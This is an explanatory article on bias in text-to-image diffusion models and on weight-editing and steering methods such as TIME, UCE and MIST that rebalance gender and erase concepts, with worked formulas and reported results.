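# Concept Replacement and Semantic Steering for Reducing Bias in Text-to-Image Generators

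## What is bias in an image generator, and where can it be changed?

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Google's Imagen and OpenAI's GPT Image. Many of them, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image appears.

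No prompt specifies everything in an image. "A photo of a CEO" names only a job, but the person shown must have an apparent sex, age and skin colour. Researchers call such a prompt under-specified because the model has to fill in the missing details, which it often does with a stereotype. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) reports that only 4% of the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from this prompt contained women.

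Developers could filter the training images and retrain the model, but that takes a lot of time and energy, so researchers have looked for corrections that work on a trained model. Concept replacement methods find where a concept is represented or depicted and substitute another. Steering methods push the generation along a direction that represents an attribute such as gender. Both kinds of method act at particular stages between the prompt and the finished image.

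### From prompt to picture

Suppose someone types "a photo of a CEO" into Stable Diffusion. The prompt first goes to a text encoder, usually CLIP, a ready-made network trained to match captions with images. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. This list of vectors is the text embedding. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "CEO" in "a female CEO" differs from the vector for "CEO" on its own.

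The picture itself begins as noise. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means that it works on a small compressed grid, the latent, and leaves the pixels until the end. At each step a large network looks at the current latent $x_t$ and predicts the noise in it. In older versions this network is a U-Net, which narrows towards the middle and widens again; in newer ones it is a transformer. An update rule then removes part of the predicted noise. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, give the classic form of the rule. With the text embedding $c$ added and the constants gathered into $a_t$ and $b_t$, it comes to this:

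$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,\big(x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise and $z$ is fresh noise. The other numbers come from a fixed schedule, where $b_t$ sets how much of the predicted noise the step subtracts, $a_t$ rescales the result, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise. After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into pixels. A different random start produces an image of a different CEO, so any claim about bias has to cover many images.

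The early steps set an image's layout, and the later ones add detail. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that the early steps tend to determine gender too. When they switched the gender word in the prompt after the opening steps, as few as half the images showed the requested gender. A late correction may therefore do little.

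The prompt enters the process through the cross-attention layers of the noise-prediction network. Each position in the latent supplies a query, a vector that describes what is forming there. Each token supplies a key and a value, which the layer computes by multiplying the token's embedding by two learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $m$ as the length of a key, the layer computes

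$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad O = MV.$$

Each row of $M$ holds one position's attention weights over the tokens, which add up to one. The corresponding row of the output $O$ is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Where a face is forming, the token "CEO" may carry much of the weight, and whatever its value vector encodes (a suit, grey hair, a man's jaw) then influences that part of the picture. The keys and values depend only on the text, so they are the same at every step and for every random start.

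One more ingredient makes images follow their prompts closely. In classifier-free guidance the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines the two:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \lambda\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The bracket is the difference that the words make. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference, and 7.5 is a common setting for Stable Diffusion. (Some papers write $1+w$ where this formula has $\lambda$.)

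Many recent generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of noise. The rest of the layout is the same, and the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) places the sources of bias at the same points in flow-matching and noise-predicting generators.

### Bias and harmful content

Bias here means a measured skew in what a generator produces when a prompt leaves a detail unspecified. Smith and colleagues distinguish it from fairness, which requires someone to say what the output ought to be, and they criticize the literature for often conflating the two. If 4% of generated chief executives are women, the output is skewed relative to an even split and, to a lesser degree, relative to the actual share of women among American chief executives, which is about 31%.

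A prompt can leave open how people are posed and how attractive they look, as well as who appears. "A woman firefighter" specifies gender but not posture, and Chakraborty and colleagues found that generators tend to draw the man doing the job and the woman posing for the camera. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, audited 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned attractiveness. On automated measures of attractiveness, faces from prompts for white people scored highest on average and faces from prompts for Nigerian people lowest. Most correction methods, however, aim to change who appears, and they address gender most often.

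Nudity and gore differ from bias because they are a problem no matter whom the picture shows. An operator who wants a model to stop drawing naked people wants a rate of zero for every prompt. Balancing the gender of CEOs requires a rate somewhere in the middle, and only for prompts that don't specify a gender. The prompt "a female CEO" must still produce a woman, and a correction that made every CEO a woman would just reverse the skew.

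Bias reduction and concept removal nevertheless share some tools. In *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) fine-tuned a model until "nurse" was equally close to "male nurse" and "female nurse" in its internal representations. They then used the same procedure to prepare a model for concept removal, moving the alternative wordings people use to get round a ban closer to the banned concept. This made the removal more robust to such wordings. However, a technique's success at removing a concept is weak evidence that it can achieve a target proportion.

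### How skewed recent generators are

Commercial image generators have clear demographic defaults. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) sent four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, 400 times each per model. More than 96% of the people in the 3,200 images looked white. Gemini's images skewed female, while GPT Image's skewed male.

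The largest recent count of gender in images of occupations covers older open models. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and 76.4% showed men. The male share rose from 77.0% in version 1.5 to 77.3% in 2.1 and 81.0% in SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in SD 3 Medium. Women hold 48% of American science jobs but made up between 1% and 18% of the generated scientists, depending on the version. An automatic classifier assigned the genders, and one author checked only 50 of its labels by hand, agreeing with 48. Errors at that rate could change the results for single occupations but would hardly affect the overall share.

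Bias varies between models. All six open-weight models in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) drew nurses exclusively as women and surgeons mostly as men, but Qwen-Image and SDXL consistently favoured men, while FLUX.1-dev leaned female in most roles. On race, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that Imagen 4 Fast over-represented people whom a classifier labelled white more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo or Flux Schnell did. A correction of fixed strength and direction, such as "more women", therefore cannot suit every model, and anyone correcting a model has to measure its bias first.

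A skew can even override a picture the user supplies. In *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*, Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to edit portrait photographs so that the people in them became doctors and CEOs. At the default editing strength, the apparent gender changed in 45% of the edits of women and 12% of the edits of men.

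### Where the skew comes from

The training images are an obvious possible source of bias. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled about 200 million depictions of people in a public collection of images and captions from the web. About 42% showed men and 35% women. White people were the largest identifiable racial group, about four times the size of the next, although more than half of the depictions had no usable cue to race.

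For each word in a long list of words for kinds of people, the researchers then compared the share of women in the captioned images with the share in the images Stable Diffusion generated. A straight line accounted for about 64% of the variation between words. This is strong evidence that the data determine which occupations skew toward women and which toward men. It does not show that the model reproduces the proportions accurately, because a model that exaggerated every skew by the same factor would fit a straight line just as well.

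The text encoder is another source of bias. Mansi and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for "nurse" is closer to its vector for "female nurse" than to the one for "male nurse", so the association is present before any image is generated. Measurements in *LightFair* (2025) showed that the encoder introduces bias and the noise-prediction network increases it. Guidance may also contribute. *FAIRT2V* (2026), an analysis of video generators, points out that guidance feeds the same embedding into every step, so any bias in the embedding acts repeatedly. Smith and colleagues also suspect the compression into latents, which may discard details such as particular skin tones, but they argue this without measuring it.

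Settings that look purely technical also affect bias. Roos and colleagues trained small models on deliberately skewed data, including a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The generated images followed the stereotype less often than the training data when guidance was weak, and more often when it was strong. This is probably because strong guidance pulls each image towards the average of its category, which is the stereotype. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the researchers varied the number of denoising steps for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", and the share of stereotypical images rose with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%. Such settings change the skew but don't come close to removing it, and differences in them can lead two papers to report different starting levels of bias for the same model.

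### The dispute over amplification

Many authors hold that generators amplify bias, meaning that the images are more skewed than the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this on Stable Diffusion with 62 occupations. Let $G$ be the percentage of women among the generated images for an occupation and $T$ the percentage among its training images. Their measure of amplification is

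$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|,$$

which is positive when the generated images lie further from an even split. They left out occupations in which the two percentages fell on opposite sides of 50.

A naive comparison of the generated images with all training images whose captions mentioned the occupation gave an average amplification of 12.57 points. But those captions differ from the test prompts, because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Gender appeared in 68% of the captions for female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A bare prompt such as "a photo of the face of a mechanic" resembles the captions without a gender word, and the images with those captions are more skewed. For example, women made up 25% of all the training images of engineers, but only 10% of those whose captions left gender out, the same share as in the generated images.

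| Comparison (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions that closely resemble the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions state the gender. For captions that do not, amplification was 2.05 points. Some amplification also remained after the matching, with prompts that asked for "a portrait photo" still showing 8.72 points. Seshadri and colleagues could not isolate the text encoder's contribution, because CLIP's training data are not public.

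The survey by Smith and colleagues lists the drop from 25% to 10% for engineers as an example of amplification, but the original paper used the same numbers to explain away most of the apparent amplification.

The evidence favours a modest real amplification of bias on top of a large mismatch between training captions and users' prompts. Someone who types a short prompt gets skewed pictures either way, but the distinction matters more for prevention. If the mismatch causes most of the skew, rewriting captions to resemble real prompts would help future models, though even a model perfectly faithful to its training data would still draw very few women engineers. A model that has already been trained needs a correction somewhere in its pipeline.

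### Where a correction can act

| Place in the pipeline | What a method changes there |
|---|---|
| Weights | Parameters of the trained model, above all $W_K$ and $W_V$ in cross-attention |
| Picture region | The part of an image that shows the unwanted element |
| Text embedding | The vectors that the encoder passes on |
| Noise prediction | The guidance formula, which gains terms for further concepts |
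| Hidden layers | Activations inside the noise-prediction network, often in h-space, the narrowest layer of a U-Net |
| Attention outputs | The matrix $O$ that a cross-attention layer passes on |

Concept replacement changes either the model's weights or a region of the picture. Weight editing calculates the new weights with a formula, without further training, and the change applies to every later prompt. Steering works at the other four places, mostly while an image is being made. It usually needs a steering direction, which is a vector that a method adds or subtracts to make an attribute more or less present.

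Where a method intervenes matters because the parts of a model have adapted to one another. If a method alters only the text embedding, the noise-prediction network receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. Altering only the network leaves the encoder still placing "nurse" near "female nurse". Mansi and colleagues compared four methods that each change only one of these parts. All four reduced the imbalance but produced many more images with no recognisable nurse or other target. Their paper also proposes a rival method that changes both parts, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the effect.

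### Four measures

Studies of these methods report how much the skew fell and how the images changed. Bias deviation, Δ, is the scaled distance between a group's observed and desired shares, with 0 meaning the target is met. For gender with an even target, Orgad and colleagues calculate $\Delta = |F-50|/50$ for each profession, where $F$ is the percentage of images that show women, and then average over professions. The CEO figure of 4% gives 0.92, as would 96%, because Δ doesn't show which gender is overrepresented.

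FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, using the average and spread of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from each set. Lower scores are better. The score applies to the generated set as a whole, not to individual images.

CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for the prompt. A higher score means the image matches the prompt more closely.

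LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two images are by comparing their activations in the inner layers of an image-recognition network. Identical images score 0. Researchers use it to measure how much a correction changes a picture, though a correction that replaces the person in the picture will always score above 0.

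## How can a concept be swapped by rewriting the model's weights?

The cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ act only on text, so changing how they transform the vector for "CEO" affects every later image of a CEO.

Two methods from 2023 swap concepts this way. Orgad and colleagues introduced the first, TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), to replace a single assumption, such as that roses are red. Some of the same researchers then helped develop Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which makes many replacements at once and takes a list of concepts to leave alone. Newer methods have improved on both, but several still solve a version of the same equation.

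### Moving one prompt onto another

TIME needs two prompts. The source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", is under-specified, and the destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses", adds the attribute the editor wants. After the edit, the model should respond to the source prompt as it used to respond to the destination prompt.

The text encoder first turns both prompts into lists of vectors. TIME then pairs each source token with the same word in the destination prompt, so "pack" goes with "pack" and "roses" with "roses". "Blue" has no match in the source prompt, so TIME discards its vector. The information about colour is not lost, because the vector for "roses" in the destination prompt already carries some of the meaning of "blue".

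Let $c_i$ be the vector of a source token and $c_i^*$ the vector of its partner. The original value matrix $W$ would turn the partner into $v_i^* = Wc_i^*$, and TIME looks for a new matrix $W'$ that sends $c_i$ to that same place. It minimises

$$\sum_i \|W'c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W'-W\|_F^2 .$$

The first term is the sum of squared distances between the new matrix's outputs and their targets. The second is the sum of squared changes to the matrix's entries, weighted by a positive number $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the matrix closer to the original but leaves the source prompt's output farther from its target.

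Because the loss is quadratic in $W'$, it has one minimum, and a few lines of algebra give it exactly. Setting the derivative to zero yields

$$\sum_i (W'c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + \lambda\,(W'-W) = 0 .$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W'$ on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the closed-form solution:

$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

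The inverse always exists, because the matrices $c_ic_i^\top$ have no negative eigenvalues and $\lambda I$ raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$. The same update applies to the key matrix, with target keys in place of target values.

TIME solves the equation separately in each of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 16 cross-attention layers, without a training loop. The whole edit takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card and changes 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. It leaves the text encoder unchanged.

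### A worked example in two dimensions

Token vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 coordinates, but two are enough to show what the formula does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every vector starts out mapped to itself. Let $c=(1,0)$ stand for "CEO" and $(0,1)$ for the "CEO" in "a female CEO", and set $\lambda = 0.1$. Then

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\1&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0.91&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

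The edited matrix sends $(1,0)$ to about $(0.09, 0.91)$, which is 91% of the way to the target $(0,1)$. It leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged.

Now take a neighbour that nobody meant to edit, $p=(0.8,0.6)$, which might stand for "manager". The new matrix sends it to about $(0.07, 1.33)$. With a single source vector, the movement of any vector $p$ is

$$W'p - Wp = \frac{c\cdot p}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}\,\big(v^* - Wc\big).$$

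The dot product $c\cdot p$ is 0.8 here, so the manager moves 80% as far as the CEO. A vector at right angles to $c$ doesn't move, which is why $(0,1)$ was unaffected. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks every movement by the same factor, so it protects the manager only by weakening the edit to the CEO.

### How well TIME replaced assumptions

Orgad and colleagues tested the method on TIMED, a dataset they built of 147 pairs of source and destination prompts. Each pair comes with five related prompts whose images should change after the edit and five nearby prompts whose images should not. After an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", for instance, a puppy should be green but a cat should not. The researchers excluded 43 pairs because unedited Stable Diffusion often failed to draw the destination even when the prompt described it in full. For each of the remaining 104, they edited a fresh copy of the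 model and generated 24 images per prompt. They then used CLIP to measure whether each image matched the source or the destination wording better.

| Measure | Share of images that count | Unedited model | After TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Source prompt, image shows the new attribute | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Generality | Related prompts, image shows the new attribute | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Specificity | Nearby prompts, image keeps the old attribute | 90.1% | 68.3% |

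The edit usually worked and carried over to most related prompts. But specificity fell, meaning that nearly a third of the images for nearby prompts no longer counted as unedited. FID and CLIP score on ordinary captions hardly changed (12.67 to 12.10 and 31.24 to 30.88). This is only limited reassurance, because few ordinary captions are close to any one edited concept.

A second experiment varied $\lambda$ on a small validation set. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 100,000, generality fell from 67.8% to 33.1%, while specificity rose only from 65.4% to 74.5%. This fits the two-dimensional example, where a larger $\lambda$ weakened both the wanted and unwanted effects. Fine-tuning the text encoder towards the same targets took ten minutes, and no setting came close to TIME's balance between generality and specificity.

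TIME only rearranges what a model can already draw. Its success on a given pair correlated strongly (0.73) with how well the unedited model drew the destination from a full description. It also works poorly with many edits at once. When Orgad and colleagues put 82 edits into one model, efficacy was still 89%, but specificity dropped to 47%.

### Using TIME to balance gender

Turning roses blue requires a complete edit, but balancing gender requires moving the source prompt only part of the way toward the target prompt. The partial move is meant to change how often random starting noise produces an image of a woman.

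Orgad and colleagues tried this on 35 professions. The destination prompt always named the less common gender, as in "a female CEO" or "a male nurse". For each profession, they searched for the $\lambda$ that gave a roughly even gender split on a single prompt, such as "A photo of a CEO". They then measured the result on five other prompts, such as "A CEO laughing". The chosen values ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks.

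Average bias deviation, Δ, fell from 0.57 to 0.28. The share of women rose from 2.4% to 49.6% among farmers and from 4% to 35.2% among CEOs, and fell from 99.2% to 56% among housekeepers. Some professions overshot an even split, with teachers going from 84.8% women to 35.2% and lawyers from 28.8% to 61.6%. Nurses, at 92% women after the edit, and construction workers, at 11.2%, barely changed.

One cause is probably that the researchers tuned $\lambda$ on one wording and tested on others. "A painting of a designer" gave 76% women and "a designer laughing" gave 16%, so a setting that balances one of these prompts will not balance the other.

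Prompts that specified a gender still mostly produced that gender after the edits. After edits towards men, prompts for "a female" member of a profession produced women 99.7% of the time, down from 100%. After edits towards women, prompts for "a male" member produced men 88.4% of the time, down from 94%.

The result of 0.28 comes from editing the professions one at a time. When all of them were edited in one model, as a usable product would require, Δ fell only to 0.48. The edits interfered with one another, most strongly between professions with the same stereotypical gender. For example, raising the share of women among software developers also raised it among CEOs.

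### Adding a list of concepts to protect

UCE deals with the neighbours by naming them. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced TIME's general penalty on change with two lists, an edit list $E$ and a preserve list $P$. The loss becomes

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|W'c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\|W'c_j - Wc_j\|^2 ,$$

and the same algebra as before gives

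$$W' = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{P} Wc_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

TIME is the special case of UCE in which the preserve list contains only the coordinate axes, each with weight $\lambda$. UCE can give extra protection to concepts the editor chooses, such as the other professions.

Return to the two-dimensional example and put the manager, $p=(0.8,0.6)$, on the preserve list. Two vectors that point in different directions determine a 2×2 matrix completely, so UCE can satisfy both demands exactly:

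$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&1.33\\1&-0.33\end{pmatrix}.$$

The CEO now lands on $(0,1)$ and the manager stays at $(0.8,0.6)$. But $(0,1)$, the vector for "a female CEO", moves to $(1.33,-0.33)$, which is almost the direction that used to mean plain "CEO". This vector was on neither list, and TIME had left it untouched. It moves because $(0,1)$ equals $(p-0.8c)/0.6$, so fixing the images of $p$ and $c$ also fixes its image. An editor could try to prevent this by listing $(0,1)$ as well, but the three requirements would then conflict.

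A space with 768 coordinates has far more room, so a short list does much less harm. However, the inverse in the formula exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space, so for shorter lists Gandikota and colleagues add the coordinate axes to the preserve list. In the example, adding the axes at weight 0.1 produces a compromise in which the CEO goes to $(0.19,0.81)$, $(0,1)$ goes to $(0.84,0.16)$, and even the protected manager shifts to $(0.66,0.74)$.

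A vector on the preserve list can therefore still move. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, proved a general version of this for edits with one target. If a protected vector is correlated with the target, in a sense that takes account of all the listed vectors, it must move at least a fixed fraction as far as the target does. In the compromise above, that fraction is about 17%. Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the best edit from only those that leave every listed vector unchanged. In their tests on Stable Diffusion and FLUX, this method removed concepts about as well as rival methods and preserved other concepts better. The method does not protect unlisted vectors. In the two-dimensional case, it produces the matrix above, with the same damage to $(0,1)$.

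### One formula for erasing, moderating and debiasing

Gandikota and colleagues choose the target $v_i^*$ based on the edit's purpose, so it doesn't have to come from a more detailed version of the same prompt.

| Purpose | Example on the edit list | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | An artist's name | The original output for "art" |
| Moderating | "nudity" | The original output for an empty prompt |
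| Debiasing | "doctor" | The original output for "doctor", plus a weighted sum of the outputs for attributes such as "male" and "female" |

For debiasing, the target is

$$v_i^* = W\big(c_i + \alpha_1a_1 + \dots + \alpha_pa_p\big),$$

where each $a$ is the embedding of an attribute and each $\alpha$ is its weight. Nothing limits the number of attributes to two, so the formula can handle several racial groups at once. TIME could only move a prompt towards a single destination.

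No formula gives the right weights, because nobody can calculate in advance how far a vector must move before half the pictures show women. UCE finds them by trial:

1. Generate validation images for every profession on the edit list and have CLIP count the attributes.
2. If every share for a profession is within 5 percentage points of its target, move that profession to the preserve list.
3. For each remaining profession, set every $\alpha$ in proportion to the gap between the desired share and the current one.
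4. Solve the closed form with the new targets, update the matrices, and start again.

Suppose 6% of CEOs are women and the goal is an even split. The gaps are then +0.44 for "female" and −0.44 for "male", so the target moves along the difference between the two attribute vectors. This amounts to adding a steering direction permanently to the weights. The published pseudocode subtracts the shares in the opposite order, which would move the target the wrong way unless the step size were negative. The second step protects each finished profession from being undone while the loop works on the others.

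### How far the gender skew fell

On 35 professions, with 250 images each, average Δ was 0.67 for unedited Stable Diffusion, 0.44 for TIME and 0.22 for UCE. Of two other methods from the time, Debias-VL, which alters the encoded prompt, scored 0.55, and Concept Algebra, which works during generation, scored 0.43. TIME's 0.44 looks much worse than the 0.28 in its own paper. Gandikota and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between the professions, so the 0.44 should be compared with the earlier 0.48 for a single model.

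They also added a preserve list to TIME, and this version reached 0.31. So the list accounts for more than half of the improvement over TIME, and the loop that tunes each attribute's weight probably accounts for most of the rest.

The edit failed for some professions, which the average does not show. Developers were still at 0.51 after the edit, down from 0.90. Several professions that started near balance became more skewed. Counsellors went from 0.06 to 0.40, writers from 0.15 to 0.31 and clerks from 0.10 to 0.23. An operator using UCE would do well to put professions that are already near balance on the preserve list from the start, instead of the edit list.

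CLIP provided both the counts used during tuning and the labels used to evaluate the final images, so any systematic error in its gender labels would have gone unnoticed. For race, Gandikota and colleagues showed sample images but reported no numbers because they did not trust automatic labels.

UCE performed fairly well in a comparison two years later. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) measured gender imbalance with a different score, which was 0.317 for the unedited model and 0.028 for UCE. The paper's own method scored 0.015 but had a worse FID (87.1, compared with 69.8 for UCE). But for individual occupations, the paper reprints UCE's published figures, so it doesn't independently verify those results.

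### Erasing nudity, objects and artists

Removing a concept altogether is a harder test of how thorough an edit is. The main competing method in 2023 was ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a fine-tuning method Gandikota had developed with other colleagues. It trains the model to predict noise that leads away from the unwanted concept when a prompt contains it. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes everything else in the noise-prediction network, so it can also weaken a concept that the prompt never names.

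Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate content and counted the images in which a detector found nudity. Erasing "nudity" with UCE cut the detections by 49%, about as much as ESD-x, while ESD-u cut them by 64%. A UCE model that also had artists erased and professions balanced cut them by 58%, with an average Δ of 0.27. UCE changed ordinary images less, with an LPIPS distance of 0.12 from the original model's images, compared with 0.18 for ESD-x and 0.23 for ESD-u. However, erasing nudity with UCE is not enough for an operator who wants none, because about half of the detections remain even when no one tries to get around the edit.

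Objects were easier. In a test on ten classes, including French horns, churches and petrol pumps, an image classifier recognised the target object in 78.2% of images before erasure, 2.6% after UCE and 12.6% after ESD-u. Recognition of the other nine classes stayed at about 80% with UCE and fell to 63.2% with ESD-u. UCE did this without a preserve list for the other objects, perhaps because a horn and a church have less in common than two professions do.

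The researchers then erased growing numbers of artists from a pool of 1,000, always preserving the remainder.

| Artists erased | CLIP score on ordinary captions | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

The model stopped following even ordinary captions once somewhere between 100 and 500 artists had been erased. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. There may also be a simpler, algebraic explanation. Five hundred names are 500 vectors in a space of 768 dimensions, and the edit sends all of them to the same output, "art", so little of the matrix's original behaviour can survive. When Gandikota and colleagues erased just ten artists, they also had to put at least 500 others on the preserve list to keep the style of unlisted artists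 nearly intact.

Those edits were all made at once, but a company that receives removal requests over months would have to edit a model it has already edited. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, found that UCE breaks down much sooner under those conditions. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one after another. Before the edits, a classifier recognised 70.6% of the celebrities they meant to keep, and afterwards it recognised none. The FID on unrelated captions was 241, but they measured it against the unedited model's own images, so an untouched model scores 0 and the figure is not comparable with those in the table. The erased celebrities often came out as noise instead of the generic portraits the edit was meant to produce.

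The explanation of Wu and colleagues extends the two-dimensional example to many edits. Each edit of a single token adds a matrix of the form $\alpha_i\beta_i^\top$ to the weights, which shifts the output for an unlisted prompt $c$ by a small unwanted amount, $\alpha_i(\beta_i\cdot c)$. If these shifts point in unrelated directions, the squared length of their sum grows in proportion to the number of edits, but if they line up, it grows with the square of that number. They tend to line up because every celebrity gets the same replacement, "a person", which, like $(0,1)$ above, is not protected from later edits.

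This analysis implies that the solver should protect the replacement's vector and that each new edit should avoid the output directions that earlier edits used heavily. With both changes, the classifier still recognised 65.9% of the retained celebrities after 100 edits, and the FID on unrelated captions was 46.

### Finding the layers worth editing

TIME and UCE edit the cross-attention layers because that is where text meets image. Whether the model's knowledge of a concept is actually stored there is an empirical question, and Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, investigated it with a technique called causal tracing. It compares three runs of the model on the same caption:

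- In the clean run, the model draws, say, a house in the style of Van Gogh.
- In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
- In the restored run, the vectors stay corrupted, but the researchers copy the activations of one layer from the clean run. If the style comes back, that layer carries enough of the information to produce it.

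Basu and colleagues repeated the third run for each layer and compared the CLIP scores. They found the information scattered among the U-Net's 70 layers, in different places for different attributes. The first self-attention layer (where parts of the image attend to one another) mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle mattered only for actions. Most cross-attention layers did not bring back any of the attributes.

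In the CLIP text encoder, by contrast, only one place restored the image for all four kinds of attribute, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. Basu and colleagues used this finding to build an editing method, Diff-QuickFix, which applies TIME's least-squares formula to that layer's output matrix. An edit takes less than a second, about a thousand times faster than fine-tuning. The method removed styles and objects roughly as well as ESD, and it could update facts, such as who is president of the United States. The same edit in any of the encoder's later layers had no effect, which is good evidence that the tracing identified the right layer.

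These results are compatible with the success of TIME and UCE. Tracing restores a single layer while the other cross-attention layers still receive corrupted text, so restoring it may have little effect even if the layers are decisive together. TIME and UCE edit every cross-attention layer at once. Because all the text must pass through these layers, they are a good place to redirect a word, even if the knowledge of what to draw is stored elsewhere.

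The text encoder result did not carry over to larger models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Basu and others reported that causal tracing could not pinpoint a layer to edit in the image generators SDXL and DeepFloyd. They instead searched for a few cross-attention layers that control a concept and edited those in closed form with a method called LocoEdit. Researchers still use LocoEdit and UCE as baselines, for instance in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), which notes that such formulas vary in how well they preserve unrelated features. Diff-QuickFix was tested on styles, objects and facts, so its results are little evidence of whether editing the same layer could bring a profession to an even split.

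### When attributes compound

Balancing one attribute can skew another. Gandikota and colleagues found that 48% of the images for "a black person" showed men, compared with 96% of those for "a native american person". An edit that made doctors more racially diverse by moving them towards "native american" would therefore also tend to add men. Words unrelated to identity can also skew the results. Men appeared in 50% of the images for "person" but 88% of those for "successful person". They concluded that an editing method has to consider attributes jointly, and left the problem open.

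*MIST* (Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag, 2024) also edits $W_K$ and $W_V$, but it works through a single token, the marker that CLIP places at the end of every prompt. CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so the vector for this last token can draw on the whole prompt. Yesiltepe and colleagues noticed that replacing only this vector changes an image quite cleanly. When they gave the prompt "a woman" the end-marker vector from "a woman with lipstick", the result was nearly the same face with lipstick added.

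Let $d$ be the difference between the end-marker vectors of a specific prompt, such as "a female CEO", and the plain prompt "a CEO". MIST minimises

$$\|W'd\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W'-W\|^2 .$$

The first term is small when the edited matrix gives both end markers nearly the same output. For combined attributes, MIST includes one difference in the loss for each combination, such as "a young black woman" or "an old Asian man", and adjusts the matrices for all of them together. It stops when, according to CLIP, the groups have roughly equal shares of a batch of 200 images. MIST doesn't need a preserve list, because an edit through one token should affect other concepts less.

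On nine occupations, MIST reduced the average gender deviation from 0.86 to 0.14, compared with 0.28 for UCE and 0.38 for TIME. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the figures for UCE and TIME match those in UCE's own paper to the second decimal for every occupation, so Yesiltepe and colleagues seem to have copied them rather than rerun the methods. The starting points also differed. For hairdressers, the deviation before editing was 0.96 in their test and 0.74 in UCE's.

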